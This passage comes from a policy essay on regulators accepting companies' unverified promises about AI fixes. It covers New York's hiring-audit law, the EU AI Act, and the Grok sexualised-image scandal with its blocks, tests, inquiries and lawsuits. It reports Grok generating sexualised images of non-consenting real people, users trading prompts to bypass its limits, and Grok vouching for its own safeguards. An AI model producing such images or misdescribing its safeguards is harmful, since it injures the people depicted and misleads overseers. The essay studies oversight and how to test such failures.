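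| Both together | 44 of 120 | 54 of 120 | 1.23 |

Women applying for each job do much worse than men, but the combined figures make the tool appear to favour women because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Men would have the lower impact ratio, at 0.81, so no ratio in the report would fall below 0.8.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a hiring system at Barcelona's public employment service, used five years of records and covered the whole process, including the decisions around the automated part. It found disparities that did not show in the overall figures. Local Law 144 requires an audit of the tool only, and such an audit would miss bias that arises when recruiters choose among the people the tool has passed.

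The city's enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the DCWP had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

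The comptroller also found that the DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews concerned the published paperwork, so neither count shows whether any tool discriminated. But the comparison does show that a regulator can fail to review even published documents properly.

Complaints were meant to bring cases to the DCWP. But when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. The DCWP's guidance also asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which candidates are unlikely to know if the employer never told them about it.

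The law has had some good effects. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply, which probably changed more for applicants than a published table would have. Auditors in the interview study said that clients who at first denied any bias in their tools often came to accept it. Audits also left some firms with a single document describing their AI system, which staff outside the technical team could use to ask questions about it. This is the best evidence in either study that writing things down changes a company, though it comes from auditors describing their own clients.

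The DCWP has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration would let the regulator see a tool at work, though the employer or vendor would probably choose what to show. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to clients, reports that the department also has more staff, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. It lists decisions by algorithm among the department's early priorities under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

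### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends self-assessment to much of the economy. It classes AI systems as high-risk in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must manage its risks, document it and check that it meets the Act's requirements. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

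In most of these areas, providers do this check themselves, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. An outside body has to take part mainly for biometric systems whose providers have not fully followed the official technical standards, and for products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it falls in one of the named areas. Article 6 allows this if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. The provider must write down its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The 2024 text also requires the provider to register the system in a public EU database.

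This resembles New York's loophole, but the Act limits it by always treating systems that profile people as high-risk. Profiling means using people's data to evaluate them automatically, so a program that scores job applicants will normally qualify, however much weight the employer gives the score. The duty also falls on the company that built the program, which knows far more about it than an employer does. Auditors in New York often struggled to get data from such companies.

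National authorities have stronger powers than the DCWP used in New York. They can re-examine a provider's decision that its system is not high-risk, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. They can demand the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. So the Act allows verification, but lets them decide how often to attempt it.

The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the named areas. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the start to no later than December 2027 for those areas and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. It also proposed dropping the database entry for systems that providers consider not high-risk. Outsiders could use those entries to count how many companies had exempted themselves, which the researchers in New York could not do.

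## Written promises that a model has been fixed

The ICO accepted Snap's description of its safeguards without testing them. In January 2026 three Asian governments had to decide how far to trust a similar description from X, Elon Musk's social network, of its safeguards against a much more serious harm. Users had been using X's chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs on a huge scale.

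Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then let it return within about three weeks. They wanted a technical fix, but the company gave them a letter, a meeting or an explanation.

### The images and X's restrictions

xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok, added an image generator in summer 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports from a Virginia lawsuit that xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December. X users could then have a photograph altered by typing a few words, and Grok's account posted the result publicly.

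The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

X first responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which, Virginia argues, "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January it announced "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, but did not name the places.

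It was unclear which versions of Grok the announcement covered. People can use Grok through its public account on X, in a private chat, or through a separate website and app. When Ofcom (2026) welcomed the measures on 15 January, it described them as applying to "the Grok account". But someone who read only that Grok could no longer undress people might reasonably have thought the measures covered every version.

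### How Grok returned in three countries

Before it blocked Grok, the Malaysian regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards, according to Michigan Public (2026), and received written replies. The safeguards they offered relied largely on users reporting images after the event, as the Lowy Institute's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* explains, and the MCMC thought this inadequate. The three governments indicated that Grok could return only once the companies had shown that they complied with local law and had added preventive safeguards.

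| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Grok | 10 January | 11 January | 15 or 16 January |
| Restored access | From 1 February | By 25 January | 21 January |
| Received | Letter to the minister | Meeting on 21 January and promises of further safeguards | Explanation, and a promise to adapt Grok to the country |
| Said it had confirmed | Nothing yet; it would test the measures | That X had put further safeguards in place | That xAI's safeguards were satisfactory |
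| Reserved the right to | Block Grok again | Act on any breach of Malaysian law | Hold Grok to Philippine law |

The Philippine government made the strongest claim. Its cybercrime agency, which had led a technical assessment with the telecoms regulator, said that it had "checked the safeguards" and was satisfied. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) gives no number of test requests or refusal rate. Its headline was early on Indonesia, which still had Grok blocked. The only finding it quotes is that Grok had "previously been associated with" non-consensual images, which had led other countries to act. That was the reason for the block, and it doesn't show that the problem was gone.

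xAI had also promised the Philippines a "total exclusion of pornographic content", as AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports. This is unusually easy to test, because one pornographic image made from a Philippine connection would break the promise. But no filter catches everything, so xAI would almost certainly break it sooner or later. A total ban therefore gives a government grounds to act at any time, but doesn't help it tell a rare lapse from a filter that hardly works.

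The MCMC lifted its block after what it called "confirmation" that X had added safeguards. It did not say whether the confirmation came from its own tests or from the company's statements at the meeting.

Indonesia was the most open about what it didn't know. *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026) reports that X promised in its letter to strengthen technical protections, restrict certain features, better enforce its internal policies, and adopt procedures for responding to incidents. The details are not public, according to IBTimes UK's *Indonesia is Able to Use Grok Again*. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter the starting point for an evaluation and said his ministry would keep testing X's claims and block Grok again if it found violations.

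This was a sensible way to treat an unproven promise, though people in Indonesia got Grok back before the ministry had tested it. None of the three governments appears to have published test results or blocked Grok again since. Officials may have tested it privately and found nothing wrong, or may not have tested it at all.

The blocks may still have achieved a good deal. X announced its main restrictions four days after Indonesia acted, although Ofcom had opened an investigation in between, so it's hard to know which mattered more. A block that takes effect within a day is also a faster sanction than a fine that takes years. But the threat of a new block makes a company keep its promises only if somebody checks what the chatbot does.

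### The Reuters tests

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, ran the most careful published check, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked it to alter the pictures to show the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose. They told Grok that the people were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and sometimes added that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

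| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

The lower rate in late January may be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused to make any images. xAI therefore lacked the excuse available to DeepSeek, which could tell the AGCM that hallucinations are a problem for the whole industry.

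When Grok didn't produce the requested image, it was often unclear why. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 24 such cases across both rounds. In others it returned a generic error, gave no answer or made pictures of different people. An error message might come from a filter or from a fault that the company later repairs, so a tester can't safely count every failure as evidence of a working safeguard.

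X had partly kept its promise. The reporters found that Grok's public account was producing far fewer sexualised images than before. The January restriction was a technical fix by the two-copies test, but it covered only one product, as OpenAI's filter on names did. Grok kept making the images in private chats, where outsiders can't easily count them.

Most of the January complaints concerned images that spread on X, and a victim is better off if Grok doesn't publicly post one under their own photograph. But someone can still make the image in a private chat and send it to the victim's colleagues, which is close to what some of the reporters told Grok they would do.

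The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their tests don't show whether Grok would still have made the worst images. They wrote their requests to see whether Grok would refuse, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users got sexualised images. X had also promised extra restrictions in some places, so Grok might have refused a request from Manila or Kuala Lumpur that it granted from London. Britain may not have been on X's list, since its law against creating intimate images of people without their consent took effect only on 6 February. To check, the three Asian governments would have had to run the tests from their own countries.

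Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Its researchers also found that users could get round the restrictions through Grok's website or its image tool, Grok Imagine. However, X had promised to stop sexualised pictures of real people, not all adult content, so pictures of invented adults would count in the nonprofit's total without breaking the promise.

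A day later Desmarais's outlet, Euronews Next, asked Grok for a sexual image and got a refusal. The reply also said that users could not "reliably" get naked or half-naked images from Grok. One refusal is weak evidence of a fix, because one request in three would fail even at the 67% success rate that Reuters found a week later. Grok's statement about its own safeguards is weaker still, since a chatbot can repeat its maker's announcements whether or not the filters work.

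No one seems to have published an independent test run after January, so the public evidence on whether the fix worked is almost a year old.

### The inquiries in Europe

Ofcom also began with the company's own account, writing to X on 5 January to ask what steps it had taken to protect British users. X replied by the deadline of 9 January. Ofcom found the reply insufficient to close the matter and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In its response to a later freedom of information request, Ofcom refused to release X's answer, so outsiders cannot compare what X wrote with what Grok went on to do.

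In the following weeks Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information, which X must answer accurately and completely or risk a fine. The answers still come from the company, but they are stronger evidence than a letter a company writes to get a block lifted, because a false answer itself breaches the duty to respond.

Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images on Grok's separate website and app, where the January promise was weakest. As Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February, the Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. If a chatbot makes an image in a private conversation without searching the web, the Act generally covers that image only if it is pornographic or the user can share it with others on the service. For the website and app, Ofcom was considering only whether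 xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. Also on 3 February, the ICO opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI had used personal data lawfully and had built in safeguards against harmful images.

In its 14 October update, Ofcom narrowed its case against X to the company's duties on illegal content, after X repaired a gap in its age checks. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which sets out its evidence that a company broke the law. It planned another update before the end of the year.

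The European Commission was more cautious about X's announcement than other authorities, saying only that it would "carefully assess these changes". On 26 January it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still undecided in early December.

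The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their own risks every year. The legal scholar Vergnolle examined X's three reports and found that none mentioned Grok. X had also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included all three variants of Grok because the legal and technical links between X and Grok's developer make each variant part of X's service or of a related system. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave a chatbot out of its assessment by treating it as another company's product.

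In July 2026 the Commission approved measures that X had proposed in a separate case, but only after fining X €120 million for the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Because the Commission had found the breaches before X made its promises, there was no dispute about what X had to fix.

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is the best response when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones against Grok.

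### The American cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January and then sent xAI a formal demand to stop. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) called for immediate action against the creation and distribution of the images. That demand went further than X's promise about one account.

Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that in February Bonta's office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. Bonta said that xAI still allowed some sexualised content for paying subscribers, and that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done. He was also hiring AI specialists who could help his office check a company's answer for itself. California does not appear to have announced any further step against xAI.

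Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that X's January statements about its new restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still make the images through the separate app and website. It also alleges that users openly traded prompts for bypassing the limits and that the companies responded slowly. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

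These are consumer protection cases, like the AGCM's against DeepSeek, but here the states treat the promise itself as a possible breach. Virginia has to show that the company told consumers it had safeguards that it did not have or did not enforce, so it doesn't need a law that sets a minimum standard for image filters. It is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, and for the companies to give up the profits. Rankin notes that both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations, so outside tests may matter more in court than they did to the governments that restored access.

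### What a checkable letter would contain

Reuters asked X and xAI whether they had changed anything between the two rounds of tests and got no answer. So even if the fall from 82% to 67% was real, nobody outside the company can connect it to a particular change. A letter stating the change, the software version and the date it went live would let a regulator compare results from before and after.

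Indonesia's summary of X's letter contains none of these. Each of the four promises could have been more exact:

| X's promise to Indonesia | Details that would make it checkable |
|---|---|
| Stronger technical protections | Which filter or instruction changed, in which version, on what date and in which products |
| Restrictions on certain features | The names of the features, and which users can still reach them |
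| Better enforcement of internal policies | The number of staff, and what happens to accounts that break the rules |
| Incident response | The longest time X will take to remove an image after a report |

A promise of better enforcement means little if too few people are assigned to it, so it is worth asking how many people work on safety. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter.

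The ministry could have checked some changes by reading the instructions that guide Grok, which xAI published and Virginia quotes in its lawsuit. They included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that a person was under age. X could have promised to delete those lines by a certain date. That would have been a start, though a new published text would not prove that Grok runs on it or that it changes the images much.

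A measurable target is more useful because it concerns the images themselves. The simplest is a failure rate:

failure rate = requests that produce a sexualised image of a real person / all such requests in the test.

The letter would also have to specify which requests count, which products they go through and which country they come from. Otherwise a company can meet the target by testing mostly where its filter works. Suppose it sends 900 requests to the public account, where 1% produce the image, and 100 to the website, where 67% do. The overall failure rate is only 7.6%. A separate target for each product would expose the website's much higher rate.

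X has accepted targets of this kind elsewhere. It agreed with Ofcom on how quickly it would review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, and it submits a performance report every quarter. The News International reports that X met the targets in its first report, but that Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removes such content. X supplied the numbers itself, and they measured only speed, so it could meet the targets while leaving up posts that it should have removed. Even so, Ofcom could see whether X had kept a specific promise, which Indonesia's ministry could not do with the measures it described.

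Companies can fairly object to publishing everything, because users were already sharing ways around Grok's limits and an exact description of a filter would help them find more. The regulator could keep the technical description confidential and publish only the target, the date and the result. It would also have to accept that a company might meet a strict target by refusing many harmless requests, such as changing the colour of a coat.

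An exact promise is also easier to enforce. X can argue that its January announcement covered only Grok's account on X, where the images did become much rarer. Virginia will have to persuade a court that consumers would have understood the announcement to cover the app and the website too.

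## Why regulators accept fixes they cannot verify

Malaysia's regulator lifted its block on Grok without publishing a test, and has not explained why it didn't wait for evidence. Other regulators have given reasons for closing cases but have rarely explained why they didn't test, so the only way to judge the likely explanations is to compare them with what the regulators did.

### Laws that ask only for information or plans

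The AGCM had accused DeepSeek of telling users too little, and it said it accepted the company's new notices because they gave users more information. New York's law on hiring tools similarly requires an employer to publish its bias ratios but not to improve them. In both cases the regulator would have had to read the law more broadly to demand a better system.

This explanation fits some cases badly. The ICO only had to judge Snap's risk assessment, but the legal standard allowed it to test the chatbot. The GDPR's accuracy duty applied to ChatGPT's answers themselves. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had demanded preventive safeguards rather than better notices.

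Legislators also have a good reason to write laws of this kind. A law can prescribe a method, limit a result, or require companies to analyse their own risks and plan against them. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer use the title phrase for the third approach, which includes requirements for data protection impact assessments. They argue that the best choice depends mainly on whether the government can measure results cheaply and whether companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all.

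| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar companies, stable technology | Prescribe a method or limit the result | Prescribe a method |
| Varied companies or changing technology | Limit the result | Require planning |

Their main example is food safety. In the late 1990s the US began requiring meat, poultry and fish processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point and keep records. Inspectors can't see bacteria, a company may have to ship meat before laboratory results arrive, and plants work in different ways.

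The plans were often poor. Government reviewers examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, mostly because the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Yet Salmonella fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. The planning rules may not explain the whole drop, because the Department of Agriculture also tested meat against limits for Salmonella. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures don't control for other causes.

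A Massachusetts law required companies to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, but not to follow them. The state partly credits the law for a 41% fall in the use of those chemicals during the 1990s. But toxic emissions also fell faster than average in many other New England states, which had no comparable law. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such approaches can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

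Chatbots differ from one another and change every few months, so a law that prescribed one method would soon be out of date. How hard their results are to measure depends on the harm. Nobody can yet measure from outside whether a model has a concealed objective, so required planning may be the best available tool for that risk. But nine reporters were enough to measure how often Grok undressed people on request. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, a limit on results suits that harm better than a required plan.

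### Time, staff and evidence

Settlements are faster. The Garante got its first changes to ChatGPT in four weeks, but its fine took another year and a half. X repaired its age checks as soon as Ofcom raised the problem.

A simple calculation shows when speed is worth a weaker remedy. Suppose a settlement reduces a harm by a share s at once. A contested case would reduce it by a larger share r, but only with probability p and after T years. If the service runs for H years, the settlement prevents more harm when

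s × H > p × r × (H − T).

If a hypothetical service will run for five years, a contested case that takes three years and has a 60% chance of halving the harm would prevent an expected 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6 years' worth of harm. A settlement that applied for all five years would prevent more if it reduced the harm by more than 12%. A modest remedy can therefore prevent more harm than an ambitious one, if we ignore the effect of a ruling on other companies.

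But if s is zero, acting quickly gains nothing. A regulator that hasn't measured the remedy's effect can't tell whether s is above 12% or close to zero, so it can't use the argument for speed with much confidence. Testing need not cause much delay either, since Reuters finished each round of its Grok tests within three days.

Staff shortages are a more serious obstacle. They may partly explain New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law, although the DCWP also neglected the resources it had. The agency's recent expansion, and the California attorney general's plan to hire AI specialists, suggest that officials in both places thought they needed more people.

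Food inspection shows that the kind of staff matters as well as the number. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the Food and Drug Administration could inspect each fish processor only once a year, and for only one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspectors read the records instead. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials at the department's two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

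An authority reading a company's AI risk assessment needs similar expertise, because it has to notice what the company left out. Sending a chatbot a few hundred questions and counting the wrong answers takes much less expertise, but the authority has no standard for judging the result, because none of the laws in these cases sets a limit on false answers.

Sometimes only the company has the evidence. The Garante could not tell from outside what happened to reports sent with Replika's flagging button, and the ICO had to rely on a signed statement from Snap about a private meeting. Regulators often respond by demanding documents or requiring an outside assessor, but neither guarantees independent evidence.

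A case involving Google shows why regulators accept fixes they cannot verify. After a 2011 privacy settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the company to have an independent expert assess its privacy programme every two years. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) examined the first report, which concluded that Google's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy but cited Google's own statements as evidence. Waldman attributes this partly to the review being an assessment, in which the assessor responds to managers' assertions, rather than an audit, in which the auditor examines the evidence independently. The published report was redacted, so the assessor may have seen more evidence than it shows.

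This explanation doesn't apply to most complaints about what chatbots say. DeepSeek's false answers and Grok's images were available to anyone who asked for them.

### Blocks and defeats in court

Blocking a popular service angers its users, which may hurt a government politically. No regulator in these cases has given that as its reason for lifting a block, so it is hard to test whether it was one. The authorities were willing to impose blocks, though. Italy blocked ChatGPT and Replika, and three Asian governments blocked Grok within a week of one another.

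Italy's treatment of DeepSeek suggests that a company's cooperation matters too. The AGCM accepted DeepSeek's banner in its consumer case, but the Garante had separately banned the service. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum reported that the ban was still in place because the company had failed to engage with data protection law. OpenAI and X both met officials, made promises and were back within weeks. DeepSeek may also have had fewer Italian users to complain, so popularity could still explain the difference. In the same commentary, the Forum asked whether data protection authorities now share Europe's anxiety about harming innovation, but offered no evidence that they do.

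There is better evidence that regulators accept these fixes because they fear losing in court. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon, days before the Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine on jurisdictional grounds. The Luxembourg judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

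PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites an estimate that courts have annulled or companies are contesting about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. This share, nearly 40%, is not a failure rate because it includes fines that courts may still uphold. Amazon's fine and a €1.2 billion fine that Meta is still appealing would together make up about 70% of the €2.8 billion. Regulators can therefore expect a long fight over very large fines. PPC Land also reports that only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in any fine.

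Courts can also strike down limits on results. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture's Salmonella limits exceeded its legal powers, partly because they measured contamination that was on the meat before it reached the plant. A company like Scaleup, whose app passes on answers from other companies' models, could raise a similar objection to a limit on a chatbot's errors.

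These regulators lost on jurisdiction, fault or legal authority, not because their technical evidence was weak. The risk of losing is therefore a reason to prefer an agreement to a fine, but not a reason to skip testing before agreeing. Test results would also strengthen a regulator's negotiating position.

### Paperwork as a sign of compliance

Research on American employment law suggests that officials also accept procedures because they come to see them as evidence that a company is obeying the law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called the process behind this "legal endogeneity", in which companies end up shaping the meaning of the laws that are supposed to control them.

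When a law bans discrimination but leaves the details vague, staff inside companies interpret it, often with efficiency and the risk of lawsuits in mind, and create policies, training and complaints procedures. Other companies copy these until they look like normal good practice. Judges then treat them as a sign that a company doesn't discriminate, so they become part of what the law requires.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of formal procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the employee had little power, and when the case depended on something about the employer that a court couldn't observe.

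*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, a statistical study of a representative sample of judicial opinions from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, found that employers did much better when judges relied on these procedures without examining them. Some of that advantage may have been deserved, since an employer with good procedures may discriminate less, but a judge can't tell without examining the procedures.

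When the ICO accepted Snap's account of a private meeting, it could not observe what Snap's managers had thought. Judges deferred most in similar cases. The Italian commitment decisions fit another part of the theory, because the three companies drafted the remedies themselves and a fourth can now cite their near-identical warnings as the normal way to deal with hallucinations.

Waldman found the same pattern in privacy law. His interviews with engineers, lawyers and privacy staff describe checklists that could replace a real review. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Waldman found that companies often treated impact assessments as protection against lawsuits, although the GDPR focuses on risks to the people whose data they use. The interviews can't show how common this is, and Waldman writes that many companies take their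 privacy procedures seriously. The threat of a large fine can also help privacy staff get executives to listen.

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that as auditing spread, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems were supposed to control. An auditor can then approve a well-documented system without learning much about what it achieves.

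Researchers have applied the theory to AI policy, though mostly by analogy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies manage the risks of their AI systems, reports that many now have special roles, committees and documents for this. It warns that these become "symbolic compliance" if they don't influence product decisions, and cites Edelman's and Waldman's work as precedents. The review also stresses capacity, because companies that lack the means to follow a rule properly are likely to produce little more than documents. This prediction about AI regulation is reasonable but has not yet been tested.

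### The criticism, step by step

Critics of procedural fixes can put their main argument as follows:

1. The harm comes from what the system does.
2. The remedy doesn't change what the system does.
3. By closing the case, the regulator signals that the company has dealt with the harm.
4. The public is therefore worse informed than if the case had stayed open.

The claim that the harm comes from what the system does is clearly right about Grok, where the image itself is the harm. It is only partly right about a wrong answer to a legal question, which does most of its harm if somebody acts on it. It is wrong about people whose data OpenAI collected without telling them, because they would have the same complaint even if ChatGPT never made a mistake. A notice directly addresses that complaint.

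By definition, a procedural fix changes nothing on the day a company adopts it, but it may lead to changes later. One New York employer stopped using automated hiring tools because of the audit law. A company can also be liable for a written statement that turns out to be false. Virginia's case against X depends on this, and the AGCM can reopen a case if a company gave it misleading information.

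This kind of liability works only if the statement is specific enough to be proved false and somebody checks it. X's announcement about Grok was specific enough for reporters to test, but DeepSeek's promise about hallucinations was not. Vague documents therefore protect a company better than precise ones, so its lawyers have a reason to write vaguely.

Another objection is that no technical remedy may exist. OpenAI made this defence when noyb complained about a wrong birthday, and a regulator can't reasonably demand something nobody knows how to do. But the excuse covers fewer cases than companies suggest, since developers can make hallucinations rarer and Grok's competitors refused the requests that Grok granted. When a fault can't be repaired, a warning isn't enough, because the regulator still has to decide whether people should use the system for tasks where the fault is dangerous.

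Indirect evidence suggests that closing a case reassures people. Waldman cites a survey in which more than half of Americans believed that a company with a privacy policy doesn't share customers' information with anyone. A privacy policy only describes what the company does with the information, which may include sharing it. People could easily make the same mistake about a case that ended with a new notice, although the survey didn't cover that.

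Regulators can reply that they state the limits of their decisions, as Ireland's DPC did publicly in the LinkedIn case. The ICO also stated the limits in its decision on Snap, but its announcement sounded more reassuring.

The critics' conclusion is the weakest part of the argument, because the public may learn very little from an open case. Spain, Poland, France and several German states investigated ChatGPT in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentator recalls an official from one EU country saying that its decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently. It had not appeared by March 2026. By contrast, the ICO's closed case produced a detailed account of Snap's mistakes, and the AGCM's produced a public list of DeepSeek's promises.

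A regulator can also examine a company again, as the DPC did with X and the Garante with Replika. But both had to decide to do so, and a busy authority has less reason to look again once a case is closed.

A fairer comparison is with a regulator that closes the case and says prominently what it hasn't checked. By that standard, the ICO and the AGCM could have informed the public somewhat better. The Philippine cybercrime agency did much worse when it vouched for Grok's safeguards without publishing results, a week before Reuters found that Grok still granted most requests. Filipinos might have been more careful if their government had kept the case open.

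### When a procedure is the right remedy

A notice or a form is the right remedy when the complaint is about missing information or a missing choice, as with the objection form that the Garante obtained for people who had never used ChatGPT. Such a form is most useful if it comes before training, as Meta's did.

Requiring companies to plan makes sense when results are hard to measure and the company knows its system far better than the regulator does. But as Coglianese and Lazer point out in their discussion of food plants, the hazards that only the company can find are also the ones it can most easily leave out of its plan. A planning rule therefore needs penalties for omissions, protection for employees who report them, a regulator able to judge the plan, and some measure of results, however rough. The Department of Agriculture, for example, could use its Salmonella tests to notice if the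 plans were failing.

If no technical remedy exists yet, a warning may be the best a regulator can get, but the regulator should say so and specify which uses the warning makes acceptable. A warning to check the answers may be enough for someone planning a holiday, but not for someone deciding whether to take a medicine.

A procedure can also be a reasonable temporary measure while the regulator investigates, as the Garante's terms for ChatGPT were in April 2023. But the regulator needs to set a date for the next check. In Replika's case, users waited nearly two years for the results of that check.

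## What regulators could check instead

Setting a date for the next check helps only if the regulator knows what it will check. It has at least seven options, and the least expensive ones require only the powers of an ordinary customer.

| Check | Rough cost | Legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requests before and after a fix | Days or weeks of staff time | None |
| The same tests again, unannounced | A few days each time | None |
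| Accounts posing as minors | Weeks, since testers hold long conversations | Sometimes, authority to use a false identity |
| Company logs and internal test results | Months, with lawyers and technical staff | Power to demand information |
| Records of what the company removed from training data | Months, with data specialists | Power to demand information, sometimes to inspect |
| Access to the weights | Specialists, powerful computers and strict security | Power to inspect equipment or code |
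| Resident inspectors | Permanent staff at each company | A specific law, or the company's consent |

### The same requests before and after a fix

The simplest check is to send a service a fixed list of requests before and after the company repairs it and count the bad answers each time.

Even one test request can cast doubt on a company's claim that it has fixed a problem. In February 2026 Offlimits, a Dutch centre of expertise on online sexual abuse, demanded that X and xAI stop Grok from undressing people. It then sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that on 9 March the companies wrote to Offlimits categorically denying that Grok could still make such material. On the same day, Offlimits uploaded one photograph of a real person and got a sexualised video.

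The Amsterdam District Court found that the video raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards. On 26 March it ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images of people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Record reported that the judge wanted the penalty to ensure that the companies "actually do what they claim to be striving for".

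One video was enough to contradict an absolute denial, but it doesn't show how often Grok made such material. The court also required xAI to confirm in writing how it had complied. This is self-attestation, but Offlimits can repeat its test at any time, and xAI would have to pay if Grok failed.

Brazil's data protection authority, ANPD (2026), also tested Grok itself, using free versions of the chatbot between 9 and 16 January. It used photographs of one of its staff and no images of children. In one test, officials asked for nude images of a specific person without uploading a photograph. Grok made the images but blurred them and blocked the download, and it refused to remove the blur.

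Testers need to decide beforehand whether a blurred image counts as a failure, or the score will depend on who counts. They also need to date each request. The ANPD's week included 14 January, when X announced its restrictions, so an undated total would mix answers from before and after the fix.

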